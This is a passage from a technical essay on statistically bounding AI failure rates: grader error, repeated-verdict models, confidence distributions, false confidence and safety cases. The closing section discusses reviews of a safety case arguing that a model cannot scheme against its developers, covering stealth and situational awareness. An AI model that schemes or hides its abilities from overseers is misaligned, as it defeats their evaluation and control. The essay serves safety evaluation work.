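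In practice, evaluators estimate f and g from responses that people have labelled. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of 500 safe responses, the 95% interval for f is 1.0% to 3.7%. The corrected failure rate is 2.2% if f is at the lower end of that interval and negative if f is at the upper end. So even with unlimited runs, the evaluators couldn't tell a system that fails 2% of the time from one that never fails.

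When the labels and runs come from separate samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(q̂) + (1 − p)²Var(f̂) + p²Var(ĝ)] / (1 − f − g)².

More runs reduce only the first term. With 10,000 independent runs, 500 labelled safe responses and 100 labelled failures, the standard error is 0.73 percentage points, nearly as large as the 1% failure rate. A perfect grader would give the same precision with about 190 runs. Almost all the extra uncertainty comes from f, because nearly all the runs are safe and each could produce a false alarm.

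False positives raise the flagged rate, so an upper bound that ignores them is cautious, but one that ignores false negatives can be too low because they hide failures. If 100 independent runs produce no flags, the 3.0% bound applies to the flagged rate. The bound on the failure rate is 3.0%/(1 − g), where g is the fraction of failures the grader misses. That is 3.3% for a grader that misses 10% of failures and 5.9% for one that misses half.

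When failures are rare, evaluators can avoid most of this uncertainty by having people check every flagged run. In the example with 10,000 runs, they would check about 288 and confirm about 90 failures. They could then label a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many failures the grader missed. If they found one failure in a sample of 1,000, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged runs would be 0.47%, which limits missed failures to about half a percent of all runs.

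### Estimating grader error from repeated verdicts

Labelling is expensive, so some evaluators run the same grader several times on each item and try to estimate its error rates from how its verdicts differ. A latent class model treats each item's true label as unknown. It uses the pattern of repeated verdicts to estimate the share of items in each class and the grader's error rates. The simplest version assumes that verdicts on the same item are independent given its true label.

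*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tests that assumption. Seven open-weight models judged whether 250 answers agreed with a reference answer, ten times per answer and under three prompts. The answers came from two datasets, VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard, so there were 42 settings (7 models × 3 prompts × 2 datasets). The true error rates came from human labels, which the latent class models did not use. The false acceptance rate is the chance that a judge accepts a wrong answer, much as a safety grader might pass a harmful response.

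| Model and dataset | Coverage, share of correct answers | Coverage, false acceptance rate | Coverage, false rejection rate | Mean width, false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, VerifyBench | 0.619 | 0.000 | 0.238 | 0.043 |
| Binomial, VerifyBench-Hard | 0.524 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| Beta-binomial, VerifyBench | 0.905 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.526 |
| Beta-binomial, VerifyBench-Hard | 0.905 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.382 |

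The binomial model's nominal 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points. A judge that makes a mistake on an answer tends to repeat it, so most answers received nearly zero or nearly ten acceptances. Under the binomial model, such consistent verdicts imply low error rates, even when the verdicts are wrong.

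The beta-binomial version allows for correlated verdicts and has much better coverage, but partly because its intervals are so wide. On VerifyBench, the average interval for the false acceptance rate spans more than half the possible range. Coverage is lower on VerifyBench-Hard, mainly because of seven settings in which the judges had no reference answer and accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. The model assumes that judges accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, and repeated verdicts alone can't show when this assumption is false.

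These coverage figures are shares of settings that reuse the same answers and judges, so they are less certain than figures from independent repetitions would be. The study's simulations, which used a different type of interval, suggest that strong correlation remains a problem. With ten verdicts per item, the beta-binomial model's coverage for the total error rate was 0.95 at a correlation of 0.25, but fell to 0.56 at 0.75 and 0.36 at 0.90. Those two higher correlations are within the range measured on VerifyBench.

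A few human labels help more than extra verdicts from the grader. When graders were better than chance, labelling 10% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The researchers balanced the labelled sample by true class, so the gain looks larger than it would with random labelling. They recommend prediction-powered inference for estimating only an overall rate. This method uses a random sample of human labels to estimate and subtract the grader's average error, and it doesn't require a model of how the grader makes mistakes.

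Graders can also decline to judge uncertain cases. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use labelled data to set limits on a judge's uncertainty, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate among the verdicts it gives. Their proof applies to limits fixed in advance. Searching many pairs of limits for the best result creates the same selection problem as testing many systems, so they also report a version that divides the allowed error probability by the number of pairs. A grader with a low overall error rate can still miss rare failures. If a system fails in 1% of runs, a grader that calls every run safe is wrong only 1% of the time but misses every failure.

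## From a confidence distribution to a safety claim

Even if the developer has solved all of these problems and has a confidence distribution with correct coverage, that distribution doesn't justify every statement about the failure rate. Its definition guarantees coverage for one-sided claims, such as "the rate is below 10%", and for the same kind of claim about any quantity that rises with the rate.

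### From one run to many uses

One such quantity is the chance of at least one failure in N independent uses, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. After 100 independent clean runs, the 95% upper bound on p is 3.0%, the failure rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing 100 clean runs. The corresponding upper bound on the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 uses is 95%. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure during planned use is below 5%, the developer needs about 58.4 clean runs per planned use, or 58,400 runs for 1,000 uses.

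The expected number of failures is simpler to calculate. Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, and correlation between uses doesn't change the result. But the result does depend on what counts as a failure. In Broadwater's tests, one model produced incoherent text in 6.1% of responses, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%, so the ratio between their expected numbers of failures depended on which of these outcomes were counted.

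The formula for the chance of at least one failure is exact if every use is an independent draw from the population. Suppose instead that the population rate is 10%, the correlation is 0.48 as in the running example, and one user sends the same request ten times. The beta-binomial model gives a 27% chance of at least one failure, compared with 65% for ten unrelated requests. Both cases average one failure per ten uses, so an affected user sees more failures in the first case, 3.7 on average instead of 1.5. The independence formula overestimates the chance of any failure whenever uses share an unknown failure rate like this. Under other kinds of dependence it can underestimate that chance, which never exceeds Np.

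### Choosing the threshold before seeing the data

The developer chose the 10% threshold before testing. With six failures in 100 independent runs, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 11.5%, so the system does not meet the threshold. The developer could then look at the curve, decide that 12% is acceptable, and release the system with "95% confidence".

This change does not make the statement "the rate is below 12%" less reliable. The 95% upper bound is wrong in at most 5% of evaluations, and a claim that the rate is below some higher threshold is wrong only when the bound is also wrong. But the change does undermine the release rule. A developer willing to move the threshold to 12% releases systems with up to six failures, so a system with a true rate of 10% passes 11.7% of the time instead of 2.4%. A developer who always moves the threshold to match the bound releases every system.

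The developer also needs to decide before seeing the data whether to report an upper or a lower bound. A developer who sees the data first and then reports whichever 95% bound looks more striking can be wrong in up to 10% of evaluations, because each bound has a 5% chance of error.

### The false confidence theorem

A confidence distribution looks like a probability distribution, and adding up the curve over the values that make a claim true gives a confidence in that claim. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) prove in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that there are always some claims for which this confidence is misleading. For every true value, and for any level of confidence and any frequency below 100%, there is a false claim that receives at least that much confidence at least that often.

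The proof needs only additivity, the rule that the confidence in a claim and in its negation sum to one, and a density that doesn't become infinite:

1. A narrow enough interval around the true value receives very little confidence, because its share is at most its width times the peak of the density.
2. Everything outside that interval is a false claim, since it leaves out the true value.
3. By additivity, that false claim receives nearly all the confidence.

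If a system's true failure rate is 6%, the claim "the rate is not between 5.9% and 6.1%" is false, but with 100 runs the normal formula gives it at least 96% confidence whatever the data. Nobody would make that claim, and Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that statisticians have paid the false confidence theorem little attention partly because such cases are obvious. The theorem matters when the narrow interval contains the dangerous failure rates.

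Satellite operators face such a case. Two satellites collide if their distance at closest approach is smaller than their combined radius, so the dangerous region is small and bounded. Operators often calculate the probability of collision from a normal distribution around the estimated positions. If the position error is ten times the combined radius, this probability can't exceed 1 − exp(−1/200), or 0.5%, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. The operator is then always at least 99.5% confident of safety, and worse tracking raises that minimum.

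A low alarm threshold only partly solves the problem. A NASA team treats any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when the error is ten times the combined radius, 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

### Two systems that differ by less than one point

The same problem arises with failure rates when a claim concerns the size of a difference. Suppose two systems both have a true failure rate of 6%, and evaluators test each in the same number of independent runs. The claim "their rates differ by more than one percentage point" is false. The table below shows how much confidence a normal confidence distribution for the difference assigns to that claim, with the standard error treated as known.

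| Runs per system | Lowest possible confidence in the false claim | Evaluations that give it at least 80% | Evaluations that give it at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 100% | 22% |
| 100 | 77% | 57% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 8% | 1% |

Suppose a developer treats a failure rate within one percentage point of a known compromised model's as a warning sign. If evaluators run each system 100 times and observe exactly equal failure rates, they would still be 77% confident that the true rates differ by more than one point. A small test would therefore always appear to rule out a match.

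Martin shows that this happens for a broad class of claims, roughly claims that a parameter lies outside a convex region (one without holes or dents). In one dimension, suppose the true difference is exactly one point. The confidence that the difference is above one point then has a uniform distribution, as calibration requires. The confidence that it is more than one point in either direction also includes the confidence that it is below minus one point, so it is always higher than the calibrated value. Martin conjectures that every non-linear claim has at least a mild form of the problem.

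The opposite claim, that the rates differ by less than one point, doesn't often receive high confidence when it is false, but it is hard to establish. Evaluators can claim it at the 95% level if a 95% upper bound on the difference is below one point and a 95% lower bound is above minus one point. For two systems that fail 6% of the time, this takes at least 3,050 runs of each system, even if the observed rates are identical.

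### One-sided claims, possibility measures and confidence boxes

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, replied that the satellite problem comes from deriving the distance from a joint distribution of the coordinates, the same step as in Fraser's example of two normal means. They instead built a confidence distribution directly for the distance. When they simulated satellites just close enough to collide, this distribution gave more than 95% confidence in safety for only 5% of data sets. For one data set, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, while the Bayesian posterior gave a probability of just under 5%.

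*Confidence in confidence distributions!* concluded that confidence distributions are free of false confidence. In their *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) accept the solution for the one-sided question of whether the satellites collide, but reject the general conclusion. They simulated a case where the true distance was 2 and tested the false claim that it was either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. The confidence distribution built directly for the distance still tended to give this claim high confidence. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) objects that the false confidence theorem's assumptions don't hold here, because this distribution puts positive confidence on a distance of exactly zero. This objection limits where the theorem applies, but doesn't change the simulation result.

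Both sides agree that, in practice, each quantity of interest needs its own confidence distribution, which should be used only for one-sided claims. This applies to ratios as well as distances. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) derives confidence in a false claim about the ratio of two means from their joint distribution and gets a value that is almost always close to 1. A developer who wants to claim that a patch halved the failure rate should therefore construct a bound for the ratio itself.

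Martin and colleagues also offer a way to assess any claim, by giving up additivity. It starts from the confidence curve:

1. Give each value d the plausibility 1 − cc(d), which is 1 at the median estimate and falls towards 0 on either side.
2. Find the most plausible value that would make the claim false.
3. The support for the claim is one minus that plausibility.

This is a possibility measure. A false claim gets support of 0.95 or more only if the true value has a plausibility of at most 0.05, which happens in 5% of evaluations. The guarantee therefore covers all claims at once. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (Martin, 2023) builds the plausibilities from likelihood ratios instead and obtains the same guarantee.

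Suppose the two systems with 100 runs each have observed rates three points apart. Adding up the confidence distribution over differences larger than one point gives 84% confidence that the true rates differ by that much. The possibility measure gives the same claim a support of 0.45 and its negation a support of 0, with the remaining 0.55 assigned to neither. This protection also lowers the support for simple claims. The normal formula gives 0.954 confidence that the developer's failure rate is below 10%, but the possibility measure gives a support of 0.908 because the confidence curve accounts for errors in both directions. For a release decision about one rate, an upper bound is tighter and is valid without this protection.

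For counts of failures, no single confidence distribution has exact coverage. *Computing with Confidence* (Ferson, Balch and colleagues, 2013) uses confidence boxes, which bound the confidence from both sides. The simplest is the exact binomial pair, C_upper and C_lower. *Singhing with Confidence* (2021) checks such boxes by plotting, for each level, how often each edge falls below it. For the binomial box, the two curves stay on opposite sides of the uniform diagonal.

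Ferson and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Balch that independent boxes can be used in calculations without losing their coverage. For the difference between two normal means, with four measurements each, this gives a 95% interval from 1.10 to 5.94, whereas subtracting two separate intervals gives 0.37 to 6.67. In a 2021 reply with Martin, Balch and Ferson restricted the usefulness of the 2012 scheme to structures with nested regions, like the possibility measure, and reported that the binomial box also has false confidence. A box still gives sound one-sided bounds because it deals with the discreteness of counts, but it does not justify arbitrary claims.

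### Combining evaluations

Several evaluations of the same system can support a stronger claim than any one of them. Singh and colleagues give a general recipe, of which one version is

C(p) = Φ([Φ⁻¹(C₁(p)) + … + Φ⁻¹(C_L(p))] / √L).

At the true rate, each Cᵢ is uniform, so each Φ⁻¹(Cᵢ) is standard normal. If the L evaluations are independent, the sum of the Φ⁻¹(Cᵢ) divided by √L is also standard normal, and C is again uniform. The combination is therefore exact if the Cᵢ are exact, independent and describe the same true rate. Exact binomial bounds from C_upper stay conservative when combined.

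Suppose three evaluations, each with 20 newly drawn items, all match the developer's results. The normal calculation for the population rate gives each a confidence of 0.83 that the rate is below 10%, and combining them gives 0.953. If the second and third evaluations instead reuse the original 20 items, the three results largely share the same error, because about 82% of the variance in each estimate comes from the choice of items. A combined "95%" upper bound would then be too low in about 16% of repetitions. With 15 runs on each of the same 20 items, the correct confidence that the rate is below 10% is only about 0.85.

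The recipe also fails if the true rates differ, for example because the developer changed the system between evaluations. Singh and colleagues warn that the result is then not even approximately a confidence distribution for the current rate. They propose giving less weight to studies that disagree with the current one, but their weights rely on large samples. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) handles sources that measure different but related quantities. It turns each confidence distribution into a likelihood, then combines the likelihoods.

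Evaluators who have the original counts should pool them where the runs are comparable. Two evaluations, each with 50 independent clean runs, give an upper bound of 3.0% when pooled, but 4.1% when combined with the formula above.

### Combining failure modes

A system can fail in several ways, and the developer may have a separate bound for each. With a 95% upper bound for each of seven failure modes, the chance that all the bounds hold is 0.95⁷, or 70%, if the evaluations are independent. If they share items or graders in unknown ways, it could be as low as 65%. A developer who adds the seven bounds to limit the total failure rate needs all of them to hold, and 99.3% bounds will all hold with 95% confidence under any dependence. For modes with no observed failures, keeping each bound at the same value then takes about 65% more failure-free runs.

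This correction is unnecessary if the developer releases a system only when each mode's 95% upper bound is below that mode's threshold. To be released, a system with an unsafe mode must pass the test for that mode, which happens at most 5% of the time, however the modes are correlated. The drawback is that a safe system is rejected if it fails any of the seven tests.

### Confidence in a safety case

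A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers adapted the idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the use of safety cases in AI as limited and their suitability for general-purpose systems as contested, although several leading developers now refer to them in their risk frameworks.

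*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes bounds on failure rates among its statistical arguments for safety and notes that they are sensitive to dependence and changing conditions. But its worked example accepts a system because an estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25, without accounting for uncertainty in the estimate. If that score were a failure rate from 50 independent runs, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.29, and the system would not meet the threshold.

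Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in the whole argument. They applied Assurance 2.0, which combines logical checks, a search for objections and estimates of confidence, to an argument that a model can't assist cyberattacks. They examined a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, each component needed 99.3% confidence, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. The arithmetic is the same as for seven failure modes, but a developer can't raise confidence in an argument's premises by doing more runs.

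Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such levels for judgements about future events, but add that several independent arguments for the same claim might ease the requirement. They estimated the individual probabilities by using language models to simulate a panel of experts. This makes the process easier to repeat, but the estimates are degrees of belief with no known coverage.

A probability inside a claim is different from confidence in the argument for it. "The failure rate is below 10%" contains a probability. The developer's 95% confidence level describes how often the statistical method gives a correct bound. Confidence in the safety case also depends on whether the test items resemble real use, whether the grader recognises failures and whether the deployed version is the tested one. If the developer also gave each of these three premises 95%, adding up the four 5% doubts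 would leave 80% for the whole argument. That figure mixes coverage with personal judgement, so it does not bound the error rate in repeated use.

Reviews of a Google DeepMind safety case show how much can depend on the other premises. The case argues that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports an earlier finding that the test tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims about stealth and situational awareness in deployment. Running the same tasks more times would tighten the bound on the failure rate in those tasks, but it wouldn't link them more closely to deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that developers update models between major releases, and that evidence about one version doesn't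 guarantee anything about the next without controlled changes and new tests.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* suggests calculating the maximum confidence each type of evidence can provide, so that reviewers could reject a safety case that claims more. Nobody has worked out how to combine these limits across benchmarks, expert judgement and studies of a model's internals. Until someone does, the developer should state the upper bound and its coverage conditions as one entry in the safety case, and list the evidence for each remaining premise separately.
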